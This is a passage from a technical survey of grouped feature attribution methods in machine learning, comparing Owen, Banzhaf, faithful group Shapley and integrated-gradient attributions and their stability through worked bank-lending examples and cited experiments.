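At either bank, the Owen values of income and collateral add up to the group Shapley value of finances. Miroshnikov and colleagues call this the quotient game property, which requires the members' scores in every group to sum to the score the group gets when each group is treated as a single unit. The ordinary Shapley value lacks this property, as the gaps in the previous section showed. The Owen value has it because its second step divides exactly the amount assigned to the group in the first.

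*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) uses the property to explain models of temporal graphs. A temporal graph records timed events that link pairs of nodes, such as users and the Wikipedia pages they edit. A model might use past events to predict the next link. The method first gives each past event a Shapley value, then scores the event's individual features, its timestamp and the node it came from. With each event as a group, the Owen values of these parts add up to the event's Shapley value, whereas their ordinary Shapley values need not.

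The agreement depends on using the same value function at both levels. When an event is absent, Sussek and Heindorf replace it with an average event, and when only one part is absent, they replace that part with its average. They estimate the scores by sampling, because an exact calculation for even ten events with five parts each would take on the order of 2¹⁵ model runs, compared with 2⁵⁰ for ordinary Shapley values. The estimates at the two levels therefore match only up to sampling error. Using the finer scores, they found that a commonly used implementation of the TGAT model extracts timestamps incorrectly.

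### Conflict between hierarchies

The quotient game property compares levels within one partition. It places no restriction on what happens when the analyst chooses another. Three features can form a pair and a single in three ways, with these Owen values:

| Grouped together | "All three": A, B, C | "Two of three": A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Income and collateral | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Income and clean record | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
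| Collateral and clean record | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

At the relaxed bank, pairing any two features gives the third a score of 0, although the bank treats all three alike. An analyst who wanted to play down income could group collateral with the clean record and call the pair "security". The resulting explanation would look consistent, because the two members' scores of 1/2 each would add up to security's score of 1.

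The conflict is unavoidable for any rule with this property. Each pair has a group Shapley value of 1 at the relaxed bank, since any two features are enough for a loan. If one fixed set of scores matched all three pairings, the scores of any two features would sum to 1, so each feature would score 1/2 and the total would be 3/2. But efficiency requires the total to be 1. The Owen value avoids this contradiction by letting the individual scores change with the partition.

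### Groups inside groups

Groups can contain smaller groups. In a model of house prices, latitude and longitude might form the group "location", which belongs to a larger group, "area". The nested version of the Owen value averages over the orders that keep groups together at every level. Fulop points out that game theorists call it the Winter value, after Eyal Winter's 1989 work, although SHAP's documentation refers to Owen values.

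The calculation is simplest for a binary tree, in which every group splits into two. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, in *ShapBPT*, write it as a recursion. Let T be a set of features that splits into T₁ and T₂, let i belong to T₁, and let Q be the set of features already present outside T. Then

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁)

and if T does not split any further,

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = [ v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) ] / |T|

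The recursion starts with Q empty and T containing every feature. At each split on the way down to feature i, the neighboring branch is either entirely absent or entirely present, and the two cases have equal weight. A feature d splits below the top therefore gets the average of its contributions across 2ᵈ combinations of absent and present branches.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the quotient game property extends to trees, meaning that at every branching point, the scores of the branches add up to the score of the group they came from. Although a group's total depends on the tree above it, it doesn't depend on how the tree divides the group further down, a result that Fulop attributes to Winter.

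Suppose a bank lends only if an applicant meets all of four conditions. A balanced tree, which groups the conditions into two pairs, gives each condition 1/4. A chain-shaped tree, which splits off one condition at a time, gives them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. In a chain of ten conditions, the first to split off gets 1/2 and the last two get 1/512 each, which is 256 times less. The Shapley value would give each of the ten 1/10. In both kinds of tree, the scores add up correctly at every level.

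The number of model runs needed also depends on the shape of the tree. Rashid and colleagues show that an exact calculation on a balanced tree of depth d takes on the order of 4ᵈ runs. Such a tree has 2ᵈ features at the bottom, so the number of runs grows with the square of the number of features. For 1,024 features, this means about a million runs instead of 2¹⁰²⁴. A chain-shaped tree saves no runs, because each split removes a single feature and the recursion for the deepest features still visits every possible set.

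### How SHAP's partition explainer works

SHAP's partition explainer calculates nested Owen values on a binary tree. Fulop reports that for tabular data it builds the tree by default from the correlations between features. Rashid and colleagues report that for images it repeatedly cuts rectangles in half, and they propose trees that follow the shapes in the picture instead.

The explainer first runs the model with every feature masked and with every feature present. It then splits the top of the tree into two branches and runs the model twice more, each time with only one branch present. It uses these four outputs to compute what each branch adds when the other is absent and when the other is present. It gives each difference half the weight, then splits the branches further in the same way, starting with the largest weighted differences, until it reaches single features or exhausts its budget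 of model runs. The default budget is 500 runs in one version of SHAP's *_partition.py*.

If the budget runs out, the explainer divides the credit of each unsplit branch equally among its features. At the bank that ignores collateral, the first split gives finances 1/2. Stopping there would give income and collateral 1/4 each. Splitting finances as well corrects the scores to 1/2 for income and 0 for collateral.

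The budget is rarely a problem with eight features. But a 224-by-224-pixel picture has 50,176 features, and the square of that number is about 2.5 billion, so 500 runs leave most pixels sharing credit with their neighbors. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, an older documentation page, argues that such sharing makes sense for a continuous patch of an image or text but can be undesirable in a table. For tables, it favors another of the library's tools, which can follow the same tree without leaving credit on unsplit groups. The two tools give the same answer when the budget is unlimited.

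Another claim in the documentation, that a group of correlated features always gets the credit it would have had "if treated as a group", is correct only relative to the rest of the tree. In the chain-shaped tree for four conditions, the last two together get 1/4. They would get 1/3 if the analyst made them one unit and left the other two conditions separate, with no further nesting.

A newer tool in the library, the coalition explainer, accepts any nested hierarchy, including groups that split into more than two. The computation needed at each level doubles with every additional branch. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* tests the tool on a model of Californian house prices with eight features. It reproduced the exact Shapley values without groups and the partition explainer's scores with a binary tree. Explaining about a hundred districts took 25 seconds without groups and 5 seconds with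 the binary tree. Fulop's plots for the same kind of model show that the nested values were close to the Shapley values for most districts, though Fulop gives no numerical measure of the gap. We would expect this closeness from the interaction terms in a model where few strong effects involve three or more features.

### Two alternatives

The Banzhaf-Owen value uses the same sets of features as the Owen value but weights them all equally. It replaces the Owen formula's two fractions with 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ and 1/2ᵍ⁻¹, as if a separate coin flip decided whether each other group, and each other member of the feature's own group, was present. In the two running examples with finances as a group, both values give the same attributions, because with only two units the weights are 1/2 either way.

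The difference appears when all three features form one group. Each then gets 1/4 under "all three" and 1/2 under "two of three", for totals of 3/4 and 3/2, although the output changes by 1 in both cases. The Banzhaf-Owen value still gives zero to a feature that never affects the output, but it satisfies neither efficiency nor the quotient game property. Miroshnikov and colleagues also describe a hybrid, the symmetric Banzhaf value, that uses Banzhaf weights among groups and Shapley weights within them. The members' scores then add up to their group's score, but the groups' scores need not add up to the output. An analyst who tries to estimate Owen values by flipping a coin to decide whether to include each of the other groups will get this hybrid instead.

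The two-step Shapley value, which Miroshnikov and colleagues take from the game theorist Kamijo, keeps both efficiency and the quotient game property. It first gives each feature its Shapley value in a game limited to its own group. It then divides the difference between the group's Shapley value and what the group achieves alone equally among the members. This takes less computation than the Owen value because the group scores need to be computed only once. For five groups of ten features, it takes on the order of 2⁵ + 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) operations per feature, instead of 2¹⁵ (about 33,000).

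The two-step Shapley value matches the Owen value for the banks in both running examples, but not for the bank that ignores collateral. At that bank, the finances group achieves nothing on its own, so the rule treats the group's whole score of 1/2 as a difference to divide equally and gives income and collateral 1/4 each. A lender that used this rule to choose the reasons for a denial could cite collateral to an applicant whose collateral played no part in the decision.

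## Can an attribution method be unaffected by grouping?

Group Shapley values and Owen values both depend on how the analyst groups the features. At the relaxed bank, the clean record's score falls from 1/3 to 0 when the analyst merges the other two features. The summed Shapley value avoids this because it adds up scores computed before the features are grouped. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) require this stability and prove that no other rule provides it.

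Suppose several companies supply training data for a model and share the revenue. The players are data points, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the points in S. If payments follow the group Shapley value, a company may earn more by dividing its data among subsidiaries, which Lee and colleagues call a shell company attack.

### The faithfulness axiom

The faithfulness axiom requires a group to get the same value in every partition that contains it, however the analyst divides the other data.

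The other four axioms adapt Shapley's. Efficiency and linearity carry over directly. A group gets zero if no part of it changes the output, whatever other data are present. Two groups of equal size get equal values if their members match one to one in what they contribute.

Under these axioms, a group's value must be the sum of its members' Shapley values. The proof starts with every data point in its own group. The four adapted axioms are then the same as Shapley's, so each point gets its Shapley value. If the points in one group S are next combined and the others stay single, the single points keep their values by faithfulness. By efficiency, S gets the rest of the total, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. By faithfulness, regrouping the other points in any way leaves the value of S unchanged.

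At the cautious bank, each of the three features starts with an attribution of 1/3. If income and collateral merge into one feature, finances, the clean record must keep its 1/3, so finances gets 2/3.

### When splitting pays

Lee and colleagues also give a condition under which the group Shapley value rewards splitting. They assume that the data points are independent draws from one population, so the expected performance Ū(s) depends only on the number of points s. Splitting a group in two then raises its expected total if, for every s,

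Ū(s + 3) − 3Ū(s + 2) + 3Ū(s + 1) − Ū(s) > 0.

Economists call this condition prudence. Many learning curves satisfy it because each new data point helps less than the one before, by an amount that shrinks each time. Suppose performance is 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8 with zero, one, two and three points. The expression equals 1/8 at s = 0. A company that owns two of the three points gets 9/16 if it enters them as one group and 7/12 if it enters them separately.

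At s = 0, the expression is the three-way interaction term among three single points, so the result matches the gap formula, in which positive terms reduce the larger group's credit when its members merge. If the inequality is reversed for every s, splitting lowers the expected total, as it does for finances at the relaxed bank.

To see how much grouping could change royalties, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on four brands' logos, using 30 images of each. They divided royalties according to how much each brand's images helped the model produce a given logo. They then split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's. Under the group Shapley value, this raised the two brands' shares so much that they received more than Vodafone for images made with the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

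Another test used records of 442 diabetes patients. The researchers partitioned the patients in seven ways, by sex, age band, body mass index band and their combinations, and added up the group values for each age band. Each of the three age bands ranked first under at least one partition. With summed Shapley values, the youngest band always ranked first. That stability follows from the definition of summed Shapley values, so it only confirms that the estimates were accurate. The main finding is the instability of the group values, because its size on actual data can't be derived from their definition.

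### Which axioms should apply to groups?

Jullum and colleagues, who see "no reason to prefer" the sum, disagree with Lee and colleagues about when a group contributes nothing. Jullum and colleagues require a group to score zero if it never changes the output when the other groups are each added whole. Lee and colleagues require a zero only if the group also never changes the output when other groups are partly present. The clean record at the relaxed bank meets only the first condition.

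No efficient rule can satisfy both faithfulness and the block version of the zero rule. At the relaxed bank, each feature is powerless once the other two form a block, so the zero rule requires it to score 0. By faithfulness, each feature must also score 0 when all three stand alone. The scores would then sum to 0 instead of the 1 that efficiency requires.

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dimensions of Power* that a new partition creates a new game, so scores from different partitions are not directly comparable. On this view, the clean record's scores of 1/3 and 0 are each correct for their own game. This defense is reasonable when the analyst has a good reason for one partition, as with a card balance and the ratio computed from it. It is much weaker in a data market, where the sellers choose the partition and profit from the choice.

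Lee and colleagues partly answer the other objection to the sum, that it takes longer to compute. Their algorithm estimates a group's total without first estimating every member's score. For a group that makes up a fixed fraction of the data, the number of evaluations grows almost in proportion to the number of points, whereas adding up separately estimated scores to the same accuracy requires evaluations that grow roughly with the square of the number of points. In simulated games with 64 to 256 players and a budget of 20,000 evaluations, the algorithm had lower average errors than seven existing estimators.

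The guarantee assumes that any one data point matters less and less as the dataset grows. This assumption is plausible for training data but often false for the features of a loan application, where one late payment can reverse the decision.

### The smallest units

The uniqueness proof starts by putting every unit in its own group, so it needs a fixed list of smallest units. Economists studying cost sharing had found a similar result under a similar restriction. Sprumont (2004), in *Aumann-Shapley Pricing*, considers customers who each order some number of indivisible units of a good. One method treats every unit as a player and charges each customer the total for their units. Sprumont proves that this is the only method that satisfies two standard axioms and never rewards customers for merging or splitting their orders.

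Features often have no natural smallest unit, whereas a training set has one, such as an image or a patient record. Suppose the cautious bank's software stores a clean record as two columns, "no late payments" and "no defaults", and the bank requires both. There are now four necessary units, each with a Shapley value of 1/4. The clean record's total rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the total for finances falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although neither the applicant nor the lending rule has changed. Faithfulness does not prevent this, because it only concerns different partitions of the same units.

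If each half of the clean record gets half the weight of income or collateral, the totals return to 1/3 and 2/3. Besner (2018), in *Player splitting, players merging, the Shapley set value*, uses properties about splitting and merging to characterize weighted rules of this general kind. But to assign these weights, an analyst must already know that the two columns are halves of one feature, which amounts to choosing the units by hand.

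Copies cause a related problem. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, consider a model that outputs x₁ + x₃, with an extra column x₂ that always equals x₃. The model doesn't use x₂, but under a conditional value function, knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₃. The two columns therefore share the credit of one feature, so each gets half as much as x₁ if all three have the same average, although Sivill and Flach write that both would outscore x₁. Deleting the redundant column doubles the score of x₃. In data markets, a company can also gain by copying a competitor's best data points, and Lee and colleagues leave a general defense against this as an open problem.

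### Rules that resist merging or splitting

A weaker requirement is that no player gains by regrouping, even if the scores change. Knudsen and Østerdal distinguish merging-proof rules, under which players never gain by merging, from splitting-proof rules, under which a player never gains by splitting up.

The Shapley value has neither property. *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows* (2025) gives examples from flow networks. In one network, the owner of a link raises their payoff from 1/30 to 2/42 by splitting the link into two parallel ones. In another, two owners raise their joint payoff from 2/6 to 1/2 by merging.

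As the joint-bargaining paradox showed, no rule that divides the whole total and ignores names can have both guarantees.

One guarantee alone is easy to obtain. Dividing the total equally among all players, whatever they contribute, is merging-proof because players who merge receive only one share between them, but it is useless as an explanation. Knudsen and Østerdal therefore look for rules that stay in the core, where no set of players gets less than it could achieve alone. Their results depend on the class of games.

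| Class of games | Result for rules that ignore names |
|---|---|
| Balanced: at least one division lies in the core | No core rule is merging-proof on the whole class, and none is splitting-proof |
| Convex: a player's contribution never falls as the set it joins grows | A merging-proof core rule exists |
| Convex, and every player is worth something alone | A splitting-proof core rule exists |

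One of their counterexamples for balanced games can be restated as a bank that requires income plus either collateral or a clean record. Collateral and the clean record can replace each other, so the only division in the core gives income 1 and the other two 0. If collateral and the clean record merge, the bank requires both income and the merged pair, and equal treatment raises the pair's total from 0 to 1/2.

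For convex games, the merging-proof rule is the Dutta-Ray solution, which is the most equal division in the core. The splitting-proof rule adds players in order of how much the total would fall without them, smallest loss first, and averages over ties. Entering late is an advantage in these games, and a merged group tends to enter late.

Knudsen and Østerdal leave open whether a splitting-proof core rule exists for all convex games. No rule that ignores feature names can be one, as the cautious bank example shows. The bank's game is convex and no feature is worth anything alone, yet splitting finances raises their total score from 1/2 to 2/3.

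Real models don't have to belong to any of these classes. At the relaxed bank, a core division would have to give every pair of features at least 1, which is impossible when the total is only 1.

### The Banzhaf value

Giving up efficiency makes room for another kind of stability. The Banzhaf value is a feature's average contribution over all sets of the other features, with every set counting equally:

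βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. This is the Banzhaf-Owen value with all the features in one group, so each feature again scores 1/2 at the relaxed bank and 1/4 at the cautious bank.

The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that when two features merge, the merged unit's score is exactly the sum of their separate scores. Each feature in a set T of t features gets d(T)/2ᵗ⁻¹ from the set's interaction term, d(T). If two features both belong to T, their shares add up to d(T)/2ᵗ⁻². After they merge, T contains t − 1 units, so the merged unit's share is also d(T)/2ᵗ⁻². If only one of them belongs to T, merging doesn't change the number of units, so the share stays the same.

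The relaxed bank shows the limits of this protection.

| Units | Income and collateral together | Clean record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Income and collateral merged | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three merged | one score of 1 for everything | | 1 |

The merged pair keeps its total of 1, but the clean record, which is not part of the merge, falls from 1/2 to 0. Faithfulness would have kept it at 1/2. The guarantee also covers merging only two units at a time. Merging all three features at once changes their total from 3/2 to 1, because the clean record's score has already fallen to 0 by the time it joins the pair.

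The Banzhaf value lacks efficiency, since the three separate scores do not sum to the output of 1. Rescaling them would restore efficiency, but merging two features could then change their total, which the unscaled Banzhaf value avoids. At the relaxed bank, each feature would get a rescaled score of 1/3, and merging two would raise their total from 2/3 to 1.

This loss is unavoidable. Casajus and Takeng (2024), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, review two proofs that the Banzhaf value is the only rule with 2-efficiency and one further property. Ehud Lehrer's 1988 theorem requires the usual division between two players, in which each gets its own worth plus half of their interaction. André Casajus's 2012 theorem instead requires that a player who always contributes the same amount gets that amount. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry,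 and the Banzhaf value*, found that Lehrer's characterization does not need a separate assumption of equal treatment.

With three features, Lehrer's theorem follows from simple arithmetic. Merging any pair leaves a two-player game, and the usual division fixes both players' scores. By 2-efficiency, the merged pair's score equals the sum of its two features' individual scores. The sums for the three pairs then determine the three individual scores. At the relaxed bank, every pair sums to 1, so each feature must get 1/2. Efficiency ruled out these same scores for the Owen value.

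### Integrated gradients

Shapley and Banzhaf values switch features on and off. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks and other models with smooth outputs, moves all the features gradually from the baseline b to the input x along a straight line. At each point on the way, a feature earns credit for the change in output due to its own small movement:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( b + t(x − b) ) dt

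Economists call the same calculation the Aumann-Shapley rule. *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms for Purchasing a Shareable Resource* (2014) describes it as charging each agent the integral of marginal costs along the diagonal path from zero to the quantities demanded. Sprumont's method approaches this rule as the units become very small, because when thousands of tiny units enter in random order, every good fills at nearly the same rate and the quantities stay close to the diagonal.

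The product x₁x₂x₃ is a smooth version of "all three". Each feature has a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. At a fraction t of the way from baseline to input, every feature equals t, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is t × t = t². The integral of t² from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1/3, as do the other two features.

As long as the path stays fixed, a group's score equals the sum of its features' scores, and the other features' scores don't change. The finances group gets 2/3, the total for the movements of income and collateral, and the clean record keeps its 1/3. The scores still sum to the output.

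Grouping does affect the scores if it replaces the features with a new one. Suppose the analyst recodes x₁ times x₂ as a single feature z, so the model becomes zx₃ and its output stays the same for every applicant. On a straight line in the new features, z and x₃ both equal t, so each derivative is also t. The scores for z and x₃ are now 1/2 each, the same as the group Shapley values at the cautious bank.

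The scores change because the path changes. When x₁ and x₂ are both halfway to 1, their product is 1/4, but z is 1/2 at the halfway point of the new path. Following the old path in the new notation, with z = t² and x₃ = t, still gives 2/3 for z and 1/3 for x₃.

Even a change of scale for a single feature can have this effect. With the model x₁x₂, each feature gets 1/2. If the software instead stores the square of x₁ and the model takes its square root, the scores become 1/3 for the squared feature and 2/3 for x₂. Converting dollars to cents doesn't change the scores, because a straight path stays straight, but replacing income with its logarithm generally does. A Shapley value with one fixed reference record avoids this problem because it uses only each feature's two endpoints.

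### Letting the model choose the groups

Sivill and Flach's method, Shapley Sets, determines the groups itself instead of leaving the choice to the analyst. It searches for sets of features that do not interact with any feature outside the set and gives each set one score.

To find the sets, the algorithm measures the effect of one feature alone and the effect of all the others together, then compares the sum with the effect of all the features at once. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the feature interacts with at least one of the others. The algorithm then splits the others in half and repeats the test on each half, continuing until it finds the features that interact with the first. It adds these to the set and tests the enlarged set against the remaining features. When none of them interact with the set, the set is complete and the algorithm starts again with another feature. For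 n features, the number of tests grows roughly as n log n, far more slowly than the number of feature sets in the Shapley formula.

A set's contribution is then the same whatever other sets are present, so one comparison with the baseline is enough to score it. No interaction term involves features from more than one set, so the group Shapley value and the summed Shapley value both equal this contribution, and the dispute between Jullum and Lee does not arise for these partitions. An analyst can also join whole sets into larger groups and add their scores.

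Sivill and Flach illustrate Shapley Sets with the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where the features are independent with mean 0 and all equal 1 in the case being explained. The Shapley values are all 1, even though setting x₂ or x₃ alone to 0 lowers the output by 2 and setting x₁ to 0 lowers it by only 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to the pair x₂ and x₃. This shows the size of the pair's joint effect, but not that setting either feature to 0 removes all of it.

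On three artificial functions of seven features, the method recovered every set and had an average error of zero, compared with 0.34 to 1.14 for Shapley values. Shapley values were almost bound to do worse, because Sivill and Flach defined the true score of each feature as the value of its whole set. Under that definition, any method that divides the value among the set's members is wrong. The test does show that the search found the right sets.

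They also trained models on three standard datasets and checked how close the prediction came to the baseline after they removed the top-scoring feature or set. They report better results for Shapley Sets than for two common Shapley approximations, but acknowledge that removing a set can remove several features at once.

When all the features interact, the method returns a single score. This happens for x₁x₂x₃ and at both banks, where the applicant would learn only that all the information together moved the output from 0 to 1. Sivill and Flach concede that such a result is not useful as an explanation. The method can also return a single score without a three-way interaction. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the features x₁ and x₃ do not interact with each other, but both interact with x₂, so the method puts all three in one set.

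The threshold brings back some of the arbitrariness that the method was supposed to remove. A threshold that is too low lets weak interactions join most of the features into one set, while one that is too high misses real interactions. Sivill and Flach found that the sets varied a good deal under the conditional value function, where correlated features can count as interacting even if the model only adds them.

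### What each method keeps fixed

| Method | What it keeps fixed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Group Shapley value | The Shapley properties among the chosen groups | A group's score can change when the analyst regroups the others |
| Owen value | The match between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores | Individual scores depend on the partition |
| Summed Shapley value | A group's score under any grouping of the other features | The analyst must fix the smallest units, and splitting or copying one can change the scores |
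| Banzhaf value | The joint score of any two units that merge | Scores need not sum to the output, and bystanders' scores can change |
| Integrated gradients | Group totals along one path | Recoding the features can change the path, and the output must be smooth |
| Shapley Sets | Agreement between the group and summed values | The sets depend on a threshold, and a model in which everything interacts gets one score |

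## Does grouping correlated features make explanations more reliable?

Suppose a lender's data contain two nearly identical features, such as the income applicants declare and the income their employers report. A model can use either or both and predict about equally well. This is an example of what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data. If the lender retrains its model, it may therefore reject the same applicant again with nearly the same prediction but different attribution scores.

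Let x₁ and x₂ be the two incomes, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.98. The applicant has x₁ = x₂ = 1. One model outputs x₁, another outputs x₂, and a third outputs their average, so all three output 1 for this applicant.

| Model | Marginal scores of x₁, x₂ | Conditional scores of x₁, x₂ | Score of the two as one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.51, 0.49 | 1 |
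| x₂ | 0, 1 | 0.49, 0.51 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The marginal scores show which income feature each model uses, so they differ completely between the first two models. The conditional scores hardly differ between those models, but they split the credit between the two features, as they do with exact copies. With ten near-copies instead of two, each would get about a tenth of the credit, so important information could fall to the bottom of a ranking.

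The predictions of the first two models typically differ by 0.2, measured as a root mean square (the square root of the average squared difference). As the correlation approaches 1, this difference shrinks to zero, but the marginal scores for this applicant stay 1 apart.

### What makes an explanation stable

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models*, study how much an explanation changes when one model replaces another. They call an explanation method stable if the explanations of two models never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the difference between the models' predictions. The paper first appeared under a different title, and the later version adds results for groups that are only nearly independent.

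The answer depends on which records we use to compare two models' predictions. Conditional Shapley values are stable on real records, meaning that two models' explanations differ by no more than their predictions do. If the predictions typically differ by 0.2, the conditional explanations differ by at most 0.2 in total. We calculate this total by squaring each feature's typical difference, adding the squares, and taking the square root.

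Marginal Shapley values are stable on a different population, in which each record combines the features of two random applicants, with a coin flip deciding which applicant supplies each feature. Some of these records combine a high declared income with a low reported one. Marginal filling runs the models on such records, but real applicants almost never look like that, so the training data do little to make two models agree about them.

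In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, two yes/no features always agree, and half of all applicants have both. A model outputs 1 only if the first feature is present and the second is absent, so it outputs 0 for every real applicant. A model that always outputs 0 makes the same predictions for these applicants, and its scores are all zero. But for an applicant with both features, the first model's marginal scores are +1/4 and −1/4. If only the first feature is known, marginal filling makes the second absent half the time, so v is 1/2, while v is 0 for the other three sets of known features.

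In another example, two features share a common part with variance 1, and each has its own error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model 10(x₁ − x₂) has a typical output of only 0.14 because the common part cancels. Its marginal scores, 10x₁ and −10x₂, each have a typical size of about 10.

How unstable marginal scores can become depends on the ratio of any mixed record's frequency in the artificial population to its frequency in the real one. If this ratio has an upper limit, the scores are stable on real records, but the multiple that limits their instability grows as the features become more dependent. If the ratio grows too fast for some pair of features, no fixed multiple is large enough.

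### Why group scores agree

Scoring a group as one unit keeps its members' values together. If the groups are independent, pairing one applicant's finances with another's payment record produces each combination as often as it occurs among real applicants. Marginal and conditional filling then give the same v for every set of whole groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of group Shapley value coincide, so the marginal values are as stable as the conditional ones. This holds for any model, including those with interactions between groups.

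To illustrate the result with the banks, suppose every real applicant has either both income and collateral or neither, and that a clean record is independent of them. The cautious bank then makes the same decisions as a bank that ignores collateral, and the relaxed bank the same decisions as one that looks only at income. The table gives the scores for an applicant who has all three features, with absent features counted as "no".

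| Rule | Shapley values: income, collateral, clean record | Owen values, with finances as a group | Group value of finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income and clean record | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two of three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 |
| Income only | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

The two rules in each equivalent pair have the same group value, but the summed Shapley value of finances differs between them. It is 2/3 for the cautious bank's rule and 1/2 for its equivalent, and 2/3 for the relaxed bank's rule and 1 for its equivalent. A group's summed score therefore stays the same when the analyst groups the other features differently, but it can still change when the model changes in ways that affect no real applicant.

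Summed scores can also depend on how the analyst fills in absent features, even when the groups are independent. Consider the model x₂x₃, where x₁ is a near-copy of x₂, x₃ is independent of both, and all three have mean 0 and equal 1 for this applicant. The scores of x₁ and x₂ sum to 1/2 with marginal filling and about 1/3 with conditional filling, while their group Shapley value is 1/2 with both. The two sums always agree when the groups are independent and the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group. Jullum and colleagues showed that summed and group values are equal under the same condition.

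Real groups are rarely independent, so the later version bounds the difference between marginal and conditional group scores. For every way of dividing the groups into two sets, it takes the ratio of each record's frequency in the mixed population to its frequency in the real one. If this ratio always lies between 0.95 and 1.05, the two scores typically differ by at most a tenth of the model's typical output. Two normally distributed features with even a slight positive correlation fail this condition, because the ratio grows without limit as one value rises and the other falls.

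### What happens to individual scores

The members' Owen values add up to the group's score, so their total is as stable as the group Shapley value. The guarantee for an individual Owen value is weaker, though it is complete for a feature that is alone in its group if the groups are independent. In the table, the clean record's Owen value is the same for both rules in each pair, but its Shapley value differs.

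When a feature is grouped with correlated ones, the bound still depends on how the models behave on records that mix the group members' values. Income's Owen value is 1/4 at the cautious bank and 1/2 at the bank that ignores collateral, although the two banks make the same decisions. Grouping can keep dependence within other groups from affecting a feature's attribution, but not dependence within its own group. The full guarantee also covers groups whose members are independent of one another, but a method that groups features by dependence will not produce such groups.

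### Forming groups by dependence

To find suitable groups, Miroshnikov and colleagues measure the dependence between every pair of features with the maximal information coefficient. For each pair, they lay different grids over a scatter plot of the two features. For each grid, they calculate the mutual information, which is how much knowing a point's column reveals about its row, and divide it by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The coefficient is the highest result over all grids. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if the features are independent.

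The distance between two features is 1 minus the coefficient. The procedure starts with every feature in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at a chosen height gives a partition. A higher cut gives fewer, larger groups.

Ordinary correlation can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line. In a test with seven simulated features, three were roughly the square, the sine and half of a fourth. Two more formed a noisy circle when plotted against each other, and the last was independent of the rest. With a cutoff of 0.7, the information-based method recovered all three groups, while clustering by correlation joined only the fourth feature and its half.

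The method can miss dependence among three or more features because it compares them only in pairs. Suppose two yes/no features are independent coin flips and a third is "yes" exactly when they differ. Every pair is independent, so each pair's coefficient is 0, but any two of the features determine the third. The procedure would treat all three as unrelated, although the theorem requires the groups to be jointly independent, not just independent in pairs.

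### How much grouping helped in experiments

Miroshnikov and colleagues first simulated two features, X₁ and X₂, that both closely followed one hidden variable, and a third, X₃, that was independent of them. The outcome was 3X₂X₃ plus a little noise, so X₁ had no effect of its own. They used different software to train two models, each made of many decision trees, on 25,000 cases. The models' predictions typically differed by 0.090, but their marginal Shapley values differed by a total of 0.265, about three times as much. When they merged X₁ and X₂, the total difference in Shapley values fell to 0.071.

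They then trained five models on versions of the data with different amounts of noise in X₁ and X₂. The table compares three of these models with the true function.

| Model | Typical difference from true function | Typical score of X₁ | Typical score of X₂ | Typical score of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 0.000 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Trained without feature noise | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.000 | 0.674 |
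| Trained with slight noise | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.385 | 0.681 |
| Trained with the most noise | 0.064 | 0.068 | 0.627 | 0.678 |

For the model trained without feature noise, all of the pair's credit went to X₁, which the true function does not use. The model's explanation differed from that of the true function by 0.960 in total, about 14 times the difference in predictions. The group scores were almost certain to be stable, because the researchers had made the groups independent. The size of the differences in individual scores is more informative, because it shows that ordinary training can produce this instability.

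The effect was weaker in a real dataset of 30,000 credit card clients. The researchers removed sex, marital status and age, then trained a model to predict default from the other 20 features. They also trained 20 alternative models with similar predictions. The largest difference in predictions was 0.267 on the log-odds scale. They then measured how far each alternative model's Owen values were from the original model's.

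| Number of groups | Largest total difference in individual scores | Largest total difference in group scores |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.388 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| 9 | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.386 | 0.269 |

Ten groups gave almost no improvement over individual scores, and only the coarsest partition brought the group scores close to the difference in predictions. The individual scores hardly changed. These results support the claim in the paper's abstract of a stabilizing effect at the group level, but not its claim of the same effect at the individual level.

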